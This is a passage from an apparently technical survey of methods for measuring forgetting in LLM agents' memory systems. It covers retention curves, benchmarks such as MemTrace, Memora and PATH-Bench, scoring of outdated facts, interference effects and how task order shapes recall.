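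The last two curves pass exactly through both measured points, so they fit the data equally well. A test after 200 sessions could distinguish them, because they give 38% and 56% recall at that point.

*Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation*, an analysis of many earlier studies, left out data with fewer than three retention intervals because it could not fit forgetting curves to them. Even three or more intervals may not be enough to determine the curve's shape. Murre and Dros fitted several curves to the relearning scores of Ebbinghaus and three later subjects, and a power law accounted for 98.7% of the variation on average, compared with 99.6% for a sum of two exponentials.

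Averaging adds to the difficulty. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* explains that when people each forget exponentially but at different speeds, their average can look like a power law. Averaging over facts in an agent's store that are lost at different speeds can have the same effect. The shop would get the same results if 56% of the facts were in a file that nobody rewrites and the other 44% had a half-life of 11 sessions, in which case a half-life of 80 sessions would not describe any of the facts.

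Publishing retention at each lag tested is safer, with a half-life given only as the two lags between which retention crossed 50%. For the shop, the half-life would be reported as "more than 40 sessions". A half-life built into a memory system differs from a measured one. *FadeMem*, for example, has a formula for the half-life, in days, of the strength that the system assigns to a record, not of the chance of a correct answer.

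### A ranking that reversed within 20 sessions

Fang and colleagues measured a long curve for two ways of remembering a user. One trained a small set of added weights after each session, so that the model could answer without any notes in its context window. The other stored facts as text and retrieved the five closest matches. Fang and colleagues asked each question as soon as the history contained the answer, and repeated it at intervals of 20 sessions. These are the shares of correct answers for eight users:

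| Sessions since the question was first asked | Questions | Added weights (%) | Text retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,438 | 59.9 | 47.8 |
| 20 | 1,052 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| 40 | 803 | 36.0 | 42.2 |
| 60 | 593 | 33.6 | 42.3 |
| 80 | 364 | 32.4 | 40.1 |
| 100 | 178 | 32.6 | 36.5 |

The added weights outperformed retrieval by 12 points when facts were fresh, but retrieval led by almost 7 points after 20 sessions. A benchmark that tested each fact only once, while it was fresh, would have missed this reversal. Extrapolating from early results would also have been misleading, because an exponential through the first two points for the added weights predicts about 7% after 100 sessions, whereas the measured value was 32.6%.

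Much of that flat tail may not reflect retained knowledge. About a quarter of the original questions were about something the user had never mentioned, so the right response was to decline. The trained model still did this after 100 sessions, scoring 88.1% on such questions, up from 81.7% at the start, while its score on questions that required combining several facts fell to zero. Habits of answering, such as declining, therefore need to be plotted separately from recall of facts about the user.

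In some systems, accuracy drops suddenly instead of declining smoothly. When Fang and colleagues put the raw dialogue in the context window, accuracy collapsed by 40 sessions because the relevant sessions no longer fitted. With a more compact list of extracted facts, it held up until about 60 sessions. A half-life cannot describe such a sudden drop, and when the drop occurs depends on the size of the window.

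### Early and late scores in MemTrace

*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared far more systems, 13 in all. It used the conversations of 20 users from HaluMem-Medium, a shorter version of the dataset that Fang and colleagues used for their curve. It drew 835 items from these conversations: 635 facts about the users and 200 items for trick questions, which asked about things the user had never said or contained a false premise. It tested each system at eight checkpoints. The system could see only the sessions before the checkpoint, and was asked about a fact only after it had appeared.

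Each fact led to three types of question. For a user's job, for example, the questions were what the job is now, what it was at an earlier point, and how it has changed. Three of the systems were models that read the whole history in their context window. The other ten retrieved material from a store and passed it to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the answers. For seven systems, the table gives the average score in percent over the first two checkpoints, then over the last two. Long and colleagues calculated the drops from unrounded scores.

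| System | Current state | Earlier state | History of change | Overall | Overall drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B (whole history) | 68.8 → 32.7 | 66.2 → 44.2 | 49.0 → 6.7 | 61.3 → 27.9 | 33.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash (whole history) | 66.0 → 39.7 | 59.6 → 47.1 | 31.5 → 11.0 | 52.3 → 32.6 | 19.7 |
| HippoRAG-v2 (linked facts and passages) | 69.7 → 45.4 | 67.6 → 50.9 | 33.0 → 13.4 | 56.8 → 36.5 | 20.2 |
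| Mem-T (several stores, trained search) | 58.9 → 40.4 | 59.8 → 47.3 | 47.2 → 19.8 | 55.3 → 35.8 | 19.5 |
| SimpleMem (compressed notes) | 60.4 → 43.8 | 58.0 → 44.8 | 40.1 → 17.3 | 52.9 → 35.3 | 17.5 |
| AMem (notes) | 55.3 → 42.0 | 47.7 → 39.3 | 15.6 → 10.9 | 39.5 → 30.7 | 8.8 |
| Mem0 (short facts) | 50.1 → 31.5 | 37.5 → 29.7 | 9.6 → 8.2 | 32.4 → 23.1 | 9.3 |

Long and colleagues warn that a small drop can go with low scores at both ends. AMem has the smallest overall drop of the 13 systems, losing 8.8 points to end at 30.7%, whereas HippoRAG-v2 loses 20.2 points and still ends at 36.5%. Measuring the drop as a percentage also favors AMem, which keeps 78% of its early score while HippoRAG-v2 keeps 64%. But a user would get more correct answers from HippoRAG-v2 both early and late. Its late advantage is clearest on earlier states, where the 95% confidence intervals are 46.4 to 55.3 for HippoRAG-v2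 and 35.0 to 43.6 for AMem. On current states the intervals overlap. Mem0's drop of 1.5 points on questions about change means even less, because it could answer fewer than one in ten to begin with.

Qwen3.5-35B had the best early score on questions about change and the third-worst late score. Long and colleagues suggest that old and new mentions of a fact compete with many later sessions, so the model fails to put them in order. The question may also have become harder. At an early checkpoint, a user's job may not have changed yet, so the right answer is that nothing has changed. Later, the answer has to include every change. A fall from 49.0% to 6.7% could therefore reflect both forgetting and having more to remember, and the averages do not separate the two.

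### Separating the age of a fact from the length of the history

MemTrace's early and late scores are also averages over checkpoints, not over ages, so a fact that first appears just before the seventh checkpoint is almost new when it enters the late score. The checkpoints don't all cover the same facts, because many facts had not yet appeared at the early ones. Testing all 835 items at all eight checkpoints would give 6,680 combinations, but there are 5,677.

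The repeated questions in *Route to Remember* have a similar weakness. In a history of at most 136 sessions, only facts from the first 36 can reach an age of 100, so the number of questions shrinks from 1,438 to 178. Fang and colleagues' results allow a partial check of whether the remaining questions are harder. When they gave the model the benchmark's own list of true facts, it scored 64.0% on the first round of questions and about 63% on the repeats, as calculated from the published averages. The remaining questions were apparently not much harder overall, although this is weak evidence about the last 178. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by using a fixed set of probes at every checkpoint.

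A fixed set of facts still leaves age and history length tied together, because every session that makes a fact older also makes the history longer. The remedy is a crossed design, which varies them separately. Suppose the shop's agent learns facts in session 40 and answers questions about them after session 50 and again after session 80. Its score falls from 90% to 70%. Two further tests, with facts from session 10 and session 70, complete the following table of invented scores:

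| | Facts 10 sessions old | Facts 40 sessions old |
|---|---|---|
| History of 50 sessions | 90% | 85% |
| History of 80 sessions | 75% | 70% |

Within each row, the history has the same length, and recall is 5 points lower for older facts than for newer ones. Recall is 15 points lower with the longer history when facts of the same age are compared within a column. Of the 20-point drop that looks like forgetting, 15 points would therefore have been lost on fresh facts too.

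Chatterjee carried out the first half of such a design, keeping the session length fixed and varying where the facts appeared. Each coding session had 100,000 tokens, and the definitions that the model (Qwen3-8B) needed at the end appeared between 2,000 and 90,000 tokens earlier. The software kept only about 2,000 tokens available to the model at any time. One version protected the tokens that later steps would need and retained over 99% of them at every distance, but the share of code checks it passed still fell from 93% at the shortest distance to 64% at the longest. A second version also renumbered the retained tokens so that the model treated them as nearby, and it passed 97 to 100% at every distance. Age therefore did affect recall, because of how the model handles position. Each distance had only five sessions, but the gap between the two versions at the longest distance is large.

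The first version's answers still contained 98 to 100% of the required names and values, but the model increasingly failed to apply them correctly. A test that only required repeating the definitions might therefore have shown no decline.

Chatterjee's longer sessions are harder to interpret because the definitions always came 90% of a session before the questions, so distance and length grew together. A version that renumbered tokens but did not protect the needed ones passed 58% of checks in sessions of 300,000 tokens, 33% at one million and 13% at two million. *MWE-ECL* (2026), a test of whether models use distant context to interpret phrases, states that its filler text also increases both distance and length.

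The second half of the design keeps the fact at the same distance from the question while the history grows. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) did this by placing the evidence directly before the question and adding blank space in front of it. Performance fell as the input grew, even though the evidence was recent and the filler had no distracting content.

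Longer histories can also make memory stores less effective. Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, kept the relevant sessions fixed and added up to 400 irrelevant ones, which took the average history from 4,200 tokens to about a million. They counted an answer as a success only if it was correct and the agent had searched its memory at most twice. Success fell by 16 to 20 points with HippoRAG, depending on the model, but by at most 1.3 points with LiCoMemory. Both stores link related information. In this kind of test, adding sessions before the relevant ones changes only the length of the history, while adding them afterward also makes the facts older.

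Testing one row and one column of the table may not be enough, because the effect of age can depend on length. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that models recalled the beginning of a text best when the text was no longer than those they had trained on. At 768 tokens the pattern reversed, and recall rose from about 21% for answers in the first tenth of the text to 42% in the last tenth. Testing at a single length could have suggested either that older facts are easier to recall or that they are harder. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three models on a full grid of lengths and positions and found that performance varied with both.

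Some evidence suggests that age alone does not explain MemTrace's results either. Fang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B on HaluMem-Medium, where a whole history of about 160,000 tokens fits in the context window, and found that accuracy barely changed with the age of the fact. They used a different model and different questions, so this does not contradict Long and colleagues' scores, but it makes it hard to attribute Qwen3.5-35B's steep fall simply to the facts getting older.

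A crossed design takes more work for an agent with a memory store than for a single long text. Moving the refund from session 2 to session 30 changes the harness's notes in all the sessions between, so the researcher has to replay the history and rebuild the store for each position. The researcher also has to adjust dates and later references to the refund. Generated histories make this manageable. Zhu and colleagues' generator can change the length of the history or the number of competing facts one at a time, reusing the same content where possible.

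## Scoring facts that have been changed or withdrawn

On a retention curve, every lost fact counts as a failure, which is right only for facts that stay true. Once the customer with the broken lamp has accepted the voucher, the shop owes 30 euros, and an agent that still answers "60 euros" has retained the original fact but is wrong. If the scorer uses the answer from session 2, it will count the correct reply, "30 euros", as forgetting. A test with changing facts therefore needs a dated answer key that lists what is true at the time of each question.

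Even with a correct answer key, a scorer that only looks for the right fact can pass a bad answer. "We owe you 30 euros, and your 60-euro refund is on its way" contains the right amount, but the customer cannot tell how much to expect. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. Their model read a list of numbered statements in which a later, invented statement replaced Charles Dickens with Charles Darwin as the author of *Our Mutual Friend*. It answered "Charles Darwin (incorrect, replaced by Charles Dickens)", which reverses the order of the replacement. The scorer passed this answer because it contained "Charles Darwin". The same scorer accepted the outdated "rugby union" because it contains the current answer, "rugby", and rejected "goalie" because the key had "goaltender".

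### A score that penalizes outdated facts

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, try to close this gap with a benchmark called Memora. Each question comes with a list of current facts that the answer should include and a list of outdated facts that it should leave out. Three LLM judges vote on every item, and their verdicts agreed with human annotators 88.3% of the time. Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA) combines the two lists:

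FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ × (1 − FAA))

λ = N_forget ÷ (N_presence + N_forget)

MPA is the share of required facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. N_presence is the number of required facts, and N_forget is the number of outdated facts.

One of Memora's simulated users first prefers non-fiction and later moves to contemporary fiction. Suppose a question about this user's taste has one required fact (contemporary fiction) and one outdated fact (non-fiction), so λ is 1/2. An answer that states both has an MPA of 1 and an FAA of 0, and scores 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the scores for four possible answers:

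| Answer | MPA | FAA | FAMA | Score for the right fact alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You like contemporary fiction." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "You like contemporary fiction and non-fiction." | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "You like non-fiction." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

FAMA penalizes the mixed answer, but it gives the same zero to an outdated answer and to an honest "I don't know". Its penalty for outdated facts is also fairly light. The penalty λ × (1 − FAA) simplifies to the number of outdated facts in the answer divided by the total number of items on both lists. Leaving out a required fact lowers the score by 1/N_presence, which is always more than the penalty for stating one outdated fact. With four required facts and one outdated fact, an answer loses 25 points out of 100 for an omission and 20 for an outdated statement. Memora's questions have about 5 items each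 in its shortest version and about 16 in its longest, so a single outdated statement typically lowers the score by around 20 points in the shortest version and 6 in the longest.

### Results over a week, a month and a quarter

Memora has ten simulated users, with an average of 155 sessions each in the weekly version, 615 in the monthly version and 1,991 in the quarterly version. About a third of the events that affect memory are changes or deletions. The agent answers questions that require it to remember facts, reason over several of them (for example, to work out how much of a budget is left) or recommend something.

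Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems, all of which used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. They also tested four newer language models that read as much of the history as fitted in their context windows. The table gives the average share of required facts present, minus the penalty for outdated ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. The figures are calculated from the published totals, and those for the language models come from runs without extra reasoning.

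| | Weekly | Monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six memory systems, average | 48.9 − 6.1 = 42.8 | 36.0 − 8.2 = 27.8 | 34.4 − 9.8 = 24.6 |
| A-Mem, one of the six | 39.3 − 3.0 = 36.3 | 37.3 − 9.8 = 27.5 | 39.5 − 12.6 = 26.9 |
| Four language models, average | 37.3 − 10.9 = 26.4 | 32.5 − 8.7 = 23.8 | 30.6 − 5.9 = 24.7 |

A-Mem shows most clearly why the penalty matters. It included about as many required facts after a quarter as after a week, but its penalty quadrupled. A score based only on required facts would have shown no decline. The penalty can also change rankings. In the monthly version, A-Mem and MemoryOS included more required facts than Nemori, but Nemori ranked above both because it repeated fewer outdated ones.

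For the language models, the penalty shrank as the history grew. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to the context window, which can't hold a long history, so the model never sees some old preferences and can't repeat them. A small penalty therefore doesn't show that a model handles updates well. The growing penalty for the memory systems is also ambiguous, because longer histories also gave them more outdated facts to repeat. Each question involved an average of 2.7 updates or deletions in the weekly version and 14.8 in the quarterly version.

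Outdated facts caused more errors in recommendations than in other kinds of question. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong answers from the best memory system for each kind of question and traced 16 of the recommendation errors to outdated memories. In the other two kinds, most or all errors came from retrieving only some of the relevant facts.

### Invented updates in MemoryAgentBench

Memora's updates are plausible changes in a person's life. MemoryAgentBench, which Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) introduced in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, uses direct contradictions instead. Its test of selective forgetting, FactConsolidation, takes pairs of statements from MQUAKE, a dataset for research on editing what models know. Each pair has a true statement and a later rewrite that contradicts it. The agent reads a long numbered list of these statements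 in pieces, and is told that higher numbers are newer and that it should use the newest statement when two conflict. Single-hop questions need one fact, such as the country where a sport began, while multi-hop questions need several linked facts, such as who someone's spouse was and where that spouse died.

With lists of about 262,000 tokens, GPT-4o did best on the single-hop questions, at 60%. HippoRAG-v2 reached 54% and Mem0 18%. No system got more than 7% of the multi-hop questions right. To check that the task was solvable, Hu and colleagues gave shorter lists to o4-mini, a reasoning model. At 6,000 tokens it scored 100% on single-hop and 80% on multi-hop questions, but at 32,000 tokens its scores fell to 61% and 14%.

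These models are now old, and accuracy alone does not show how many of the wrong answers were outdated. *MoM* (2026) reports accuracy and the rate of outdated answers separately. HippoRAG-v2's single-hop accuracy fell from 69% with the shortest lists to 39% with the longest, and its rate of outdated answers on longer lists was 22 to 36%. P-Mem, a system that demotes an old fact as soon as a new one arrives, kept that rate at 4 to 7%.

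The main criticism of FactConsolidation is that its updates contradict what the model learned in training. The "current" facts are false in the real world and the outdated ones are true. For example, the capital of France changes from Paris to Harare, and Germany moves to Africa. When Poikarayil and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the questions without the list of facts, it correctly answered 19 of the 26 whose facts never changed and none of the 74 whose facts did. A model that answers "Paris" after reading the list may have failed to apply the update, or it may have given more weight to its training than to the list.

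In *CMI-Mem*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.7-Max, the model that wrote the answers, sometimes overrode the planted facts. The single-hop score therefore partly measures that model rather than the memory store. The researchers dropped the multi-hop questions, arguing that the planted facts are so recognizable that the score hardly depends on the quality of the memory. They also replaced the text-matching scorer with an LLM judge, because long answers can contain the right words by accident.

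The invented facts have the advantage that a model cannot get the changed ones right from pretraining, as the zero out of 74 shows. Private facts about made-up people would keep this advantage without the conflict, because nothing in a model's training indicates whether, for example, a shop owes a particular customer 30 euros or 60.

### Old facts that harm new ones, and the reverse

Psychologists call it proactive interference when old material makes new material harder to recall, as it would if the shop's agent kept answering "60 euros" after the voucher. In retroactive interference, new material makes old material harder to recall, so the agent might no longer be able to tell an accountant what the original refund was.

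Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, measured the proactive kind in the context window. Their models read a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" followed later by "visual art: seascape", and then had to give the latest value for each category. Every category received between 3 and 400 values, with the categories mixed together. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of values:

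accuracy ≈ a − b × log(number of values)

The score therefore drops about as many points between 4 and 40 values as between 40 and 400. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category, although at the highest counts the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values helped only a little.

More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. The stream always had 46 categories with the same number of values each, and they varied how many of the latest values the models had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when asked for two categories and below 5% when asked for all 46. Length alone cannot explain that drop. But the number of old values per category did not change either, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effect of old values.

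*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compares the two kinds of interference by giving 39 models the same streams and asking for either the first value or the latest. With 3 values per category, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Over the whole range, all 39 models did better on the first value, so proactive interference was always stronger. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable tests. The gap varied widely between models. On a scale that runs to about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170.

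When models got the latest value wrong, they most often gave an older one from the same category, whereas their most common error on the first value was to give no answer. Part of the gap may come from the layout, since the first values appear together at the start of the stream while the latest ones are scattered among updates to other categories. All the evidence comes from lists of word pairs, which are far more repetitive than a customer's history.

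Only retroactive interference resembles catastrophic forgetting, because in both cases new material harms memory of old material. In proactive interference, old material persists too strongly and harms memory of new material. Backward transfer does not measure this because it tracks scores on old tasks. Proactive interference would lower the score on a new task just after learning, which Chaudhry and colleagues' measure of intransigence can detect.

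The effect also resembles catastrophic forgetting only in the direction of the harm, with later information impairing recall of earlier information. Chattaraj and Raj point out that the values in their test compete within a single text, whereas catastrophic forgetting comes from training that changes the weights. A researcher can undo the harm within a text by deleting the later updates and asking again.

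### Swapping one unrelated statement for an obsolete one

A stream with hundreds of old values is an extreme case, but a single old value can be enough. Poikarayil and colleagues took the 74 FactConsolidation questions whose facts had changed and gave the model only four statements for each. One version contained the current statement and three unrelated ones. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete one. Both versions used the same prompt, which explained that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

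Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly when the prompt left out the obsolete statement, but only 33 (44.6%) when the prompt included it. The accuracy of the newer and larger Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. The scorer classified all 50 wrong answers from the two models as repeating the obsolete fact. The prompt always contained the current statement and its length hardly changed, so failed retrieval and prompt length can't explain the drop.

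However, most of the obsolete statements were also true in the real world and matched what the models had learned in training, so the swap does not show that the models preferred them because they were older. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names. If a model still chose the older statement when it was the invented one, age or position would be a better explanation than training.

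### When outdated memory is worse than no memory

An agent might do better with no memory if a stored fact can override a correct one. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case, though with a simulated agent. The agent worked through 160 tasks in each of 50 runs, and at some point the tool that had worked stopped being the right one. Append-only memory, which keeps every record in use, then had a success rate of 21.0%, compared with 30.9% for no memory. When the tasks involved real files and software tools, the rates were 20.3% and 29.8%.

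Zhou and colleagues express the harm as a share of the score without memory:

pollution = (score without memory − score with memory) ÷ score without memory

This is about 0.32 in both cases, so append-only memory lost nearly a third of the successes the agent would have had with no memory. In a third test, which reversed a user's preferences, the rates were 13.8% and 83.7%. That gap is large, but the task hardly needed long-term memory. Even the system that Zhou and colleagues designed to retire outdated records did no better overall than no memory.

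All three tests replaced the language model with fixed programs to remove random variation in its answers. The results therefore show how an agent behaves when it follows its records by rule. An LLM might notice the conflict or follow the old record less often. Zhou and colleagues did use an LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on FactConsolidation's shortest single-hop lists. It scored 58.3% with append-only memory and 89.0% when the store kept only the newest fact, but they give no score without memory for comparison.

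*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) has a suitable design for testing this with LLM agents. In one scenario, an agent has to book a room and can always get the correct one from a calendar tool. Only the stored memory varies (it may be outdated or absent, for example), so a score below the one without memory means that the memory did harm. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) also tested LLM agents and found statistically reliable harm from stale records in only one of the memory systems it tested, a hybrid.

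### Reporting four outcomes

A better scoring rule than a single accuracy figure is to record which facts each answer presents as true now, and to report four outcomes separately:

| Outcome | Example in session 40 |
|---|---|
| Current fact | "We owe you 30 euros." |
| Stale fact | "We owe you 60 euros." |
| Both | "We owe you 30 euros, and your 60-euro refund is on its way." |
| Neither | "I'm not sure", or "We owe you 45 euros." |

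The four shares add up to 100%, and a researcher can plot each against lag, measured from the update rather than from the original fact. The scorer has to judge what the answer asserts, not just match words. "30 euros, down from 60" mentions both amounts but belongs under "current fact". The answer about Dickens and Darwin mentions both names but belongs under "stale fact", because it presents Dickens as the replacement.

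Some facts are withdrawn without a replacement, as when a customer cancels a delivery. "Nothing is scheduled" is then the right answer to a question about current deliveries. Questions about the past need a separate answer key, since "60 euros" is correct if the customer asks what the shop originally agreed to pay.

An agent that correctly answers a direct question about a changed fact may still fail when the question assumes the old fact. *STALE* (2026) tests whether an agent knows that a fact is outdated, whether it rejects a question that assumes the old fact, and whether it acts on the new one without a reminder. In the shop example, a question of the second kind might be "When will my 60 euros arrive?", where 60 euros is the old amount. The best model scored 55.2% across the three kinds of test.

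The four outcomes can change which system looks better. Poikarayil and colleagues first ran their swap experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with a prompt that encouraged the model to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure, and later switched to one that did not. These are its answers to the 74 questions when the obsolete statement was present, with the answer about Dickens and Darwin counted as stale:

| Prompt | Current | Stale | Both | Neither |
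|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages "UNKNOWN" | 9 | 27 | not separated | 38 |
| Asks for the shortest answer | 32 | 42 | 0 | 0 |

The second prompt is much more accurate, at 43% against 12%, but it also produced 15 more stale answers, whereas the first prompt mostly led the model to decline. Suppose a correct answer scores one point, declining scores zero, and a stale answer loses c points. Compared with the first prompt, the second gains 23 points from correct answers and loses 15c from stale ones, so the first is better when c is more than about 1.5. A shop that would have to honor a wrong promise of 60 euros might well choose the first prompt, while a film recommender might choose the second.

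## Choosing the tasks that come between learning and test

An agent can forget a procedure as well as a fact, and how much it forgets depends on what it does between learning and the test. Suppose the shop's agent learns to offer a voucher before it refunds money, and then spends 30 sessions on other work. If those sessions are mostly exchanges, which begin with the same offer, the agent keeps practicing it. If they are mostly warranty claims, where the shop does not allow vouchers, the agent may stop offering them before refunds too. Thirty sessions of writing product descriptions may have neither effect. Forgetting scores can therefore differ even when the lag is the same, so each score describes an agent's performance after a particular sequence of tasks.

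The order of the tasks can also affect scores. Qiu and colleagues tested their own memory system, LifeMem, on the same tasks either grouped by type or shuffled. With GPT-4o-mini it scored 44.13 on grouped tasks and 39.63 on shuffled ones, and with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp it scored 48.02 and 44.34. Holding back shuffled records and saving them in batches of the same type recovered 45% of the loss with GPT-4o-mini and 65% with DeepSeek.

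Task order can also change which agent scores highest. Yang and colleagues ran four agents through the same 50 tasks in two orders. Clin, which extracts cause-and-effect rules from its experience, had the highest average score in one order and the lowest in the other. With only two orders and three runs of each, chance may explain part of this change.

Tasks that seem independent can still affect each other. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that did up to 40 ordinary tasks in one continuous session with agents that started each task afresh. On average, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same either way, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower in the continuous session. In one sequence, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts but stopped at 130, and reused it, limit included, in later tasks. Runs with such fixed limits succeeded 77.2%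 of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The comparison measures how old work affects new tasks, but not retention, because the agents never went back to an earlier task.

### Estimating which tasks help and which harm

To build a sequence on purpose, a researcher has to know how its tasks are related. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, worked this out from shared skills. Their tasks involve databases, the Linux command line and a knowledge graph (a store of linked facts), and each task has a list of the skills it needs, such as filtering or grouping rows. For two tasks, let a be the share of the first task's skills that the other also needs, and b the share of the other's skills that the first needs. Then

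relatedness = 2 × a × b ÷ (a + b)

If one database task needs four skills and another needs only two of them, a is 0.5, b is 1 and their relatedness is 0.67. Relatedness always lies between 0 and 1 and is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent one task harming another, or refund tasks helping with exchange tasks more than the reverse.

PATH-Bench, Yang and colleagues' benchmark, measures the effect itself. It uses 120 programming tasks from BigCodeBench and 120 from WildToolBench, where an agent uses software tools over several turns of conversation. Yang and colleagues first removed tasks that left models little room to improve. They then tested a model on each task with and without another task as a worked example in the prompt:

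gain(i → j) = score on task j with task i as an example − score on task j with no example

Three models each ran every pair of tasks five times. A pair is labeled helpful, neutral or harmful if at least two of the models agree on the label. For coding, the models reached this agreement on 86% of the 14,280 ordered pairs, and Yang and colleagues left out the rest when choosing tasks by their relations.

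A single example in a prompt only roughly approximates a long history in a memory store, so the study also tested sets of 3 to 12 examples. Helpful sets raised the coding score by 9 to 14 points, harmful sets lowered it by 10 to 16, and random sets raised it by 0 to 4. The labels therefore still predict whether examples help or harm when tasks are combined, although the study tested this only on coding.

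### Following one task through a hundred others

Each PATH-Bench sequence repeatedly tests an agent on a single task, the probe. The agent first attempts the probe with an empty memory, which gives the cold score. It then does a warm-up block of five tasks that help with the probe and attempts the probe again, which gives the warm score. Next, it does 100 other tasks, repeating the probe after every 6 to 12 of them. In some sequences 70% of these tasks are helpful to the probe, and in others 70% are harmful. Only the tasks between probe attempts update the memory. Yang and colleagues built 50 sequences of each kind for each set of tasks and ran each of eight agents through every sequence five times, always with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model.

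With p(i) as the score on the i-th attempt at the probe and n attempts in all, the three measures are averages over attempts 3 to n:

Forward transfer = the mean of p(i) − cold score

Backward transfer = the mean of max(0, p(i) − warm score)

Forgetting = the mean of max(0, warm score − p(i))

The names match those of the standard measures, but the definitions differ. Forward transfer here includes everything the agent has learned since the cold start, and backward transfer counts only gains. Since backward transfer minus forgetting is the average change from the warm score, the measures are linked:

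forward transfer = gain from the warm-up + backward transfer − forgetting

This lets us calculate the gain from the warm-up, which Yang and colleagues did not list. The table gives results in points for three agents on coding tasks. BGE-M3 RAG simply retrieves the most similar past attempts, HippoRAG-v2 links its records, and AutoSkill extracts reusable skills.

| Agent | Tasks after the warm-up | Gain from warm-up | Backward transfer | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
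|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | Mostly helpful | 6.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| BGE-M3 RAG | Mostly harmful | 20.0 | 3.1 | 18.1 | 5.1 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Mostly helpful | −0.4 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Mostly harmful | 17.2 | 6.0 | 16.2 | 7.0 |
| AutoSkill | Mostly helpful | 6.8 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| AutoSkill | Mostly harmful | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 6.7 |

After harmful histories, HippoRAG-v2 had the highest forward transfer of the eight agents, at 7.0 points, but it also forgot 16.2 points. Both can be true because the two measures use different baselines. The warm-up raised its score by 17.2 points, and later tasks lowered it by a net 10 points or so, leaving it 7 points above its cold start. AutoSkill finished almost as far above its cold start with half the forgetting, mainly because it had gained less from the warm-up.

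The plain retrieval agent's forgetting rose from 11.5 points after helpful histories to 18.1 after harmful ones. The harmful tasks may not explain the whole difference, because the agent also had more gains to lose in the harmful sequences, where its score rose 20.0 points during warm-up, compared with 6.0 in the helpful ones. Both warm-ups consisted of five helpful tasks, so the gains probably differ because the two kinds of sequence use different probes. A probe needs enough harmful partners to be used in a harmful sequence. The forgetting measure also counts only drops, so it is above zero even when an agent's score merely fluctuates, as AutoSkill's nearly equal gains and losses suggest.

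A smaller experiment avoids the mismatch by keeping the probe the same. Each agent attempted the probe three times, with five helpful or five harmful tasks before the second attempt and five more tasks before the third. All eight agents improved after five helpful tasks. After five harmful ones, four improved and four got worse, and the plain retrieval agent lost the most, 14.7 points. This is better evidence that the kind of task matters, and that the same tasks can harm one agent and help another. The most recent five tasks mattered most. Seven of the eight agents recovered when helpful tasks followed harmful ones, and five lost part of their earlier gain when harmful tasks followed helpful ones.

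Most of the damage seems to have come from bad examples reaching the model rather than from the loss of good ones. Yang and colleagues also tested 20 of the harmful sequences with a filter that passed on, summarized or discarded what HippoRAG-v2 retrieved. Forgetting fell by 16.8 points and forward transfer rose by 3.3, even though the filter did not change the stored records.

On WildToolBench, the labels made little difference. Forgetting stayed between 1.8 and 5.7 points, and seven of the eight agents forgot slightly less after mostly harmful histories. Perhaps one worked example is a poor guide to the effect that long tool-using conversations have on each other. Researchers who label tasks as harmful should therefore check that those tasks do harm in the kind of sequence the agent will face.

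### Building reuse into the sequence

Many benchmarks simply put existing tasks in sequence. For *SWE-Bench-CL*, Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025) arranged 273 software issues from eight open-source projects into one sequence per project, ordered by date and then from easy to hard. The fixes had little in common. Their average overlap in wording was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 100 of the 273 changed files that another fix also changed.

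Joshi and colleagues expect forgetting to be worse when tasks have little in common, because later tasks do not reinforce earlier ones. But such tasks may also interfere less with each other, so the benchmark could show little forgetting even in an agent that forgets easily. Their first runs could not settle this because faults in the test software kept success rates generally below 8.5%, and the memory probably filled up with failed attempts. A score that falls along the sequence may also mean only that the later tasks are harder.

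They also tested whether irrelevant memories affect the model's answers by putting an unrelated issue and its fix before a task. The answers changed considerably, with an average difference in meaning of about 0.45, where 0 means no change. This doesn't show that the answers got worse, and two answers to an identical prompt would also differ somewhat.

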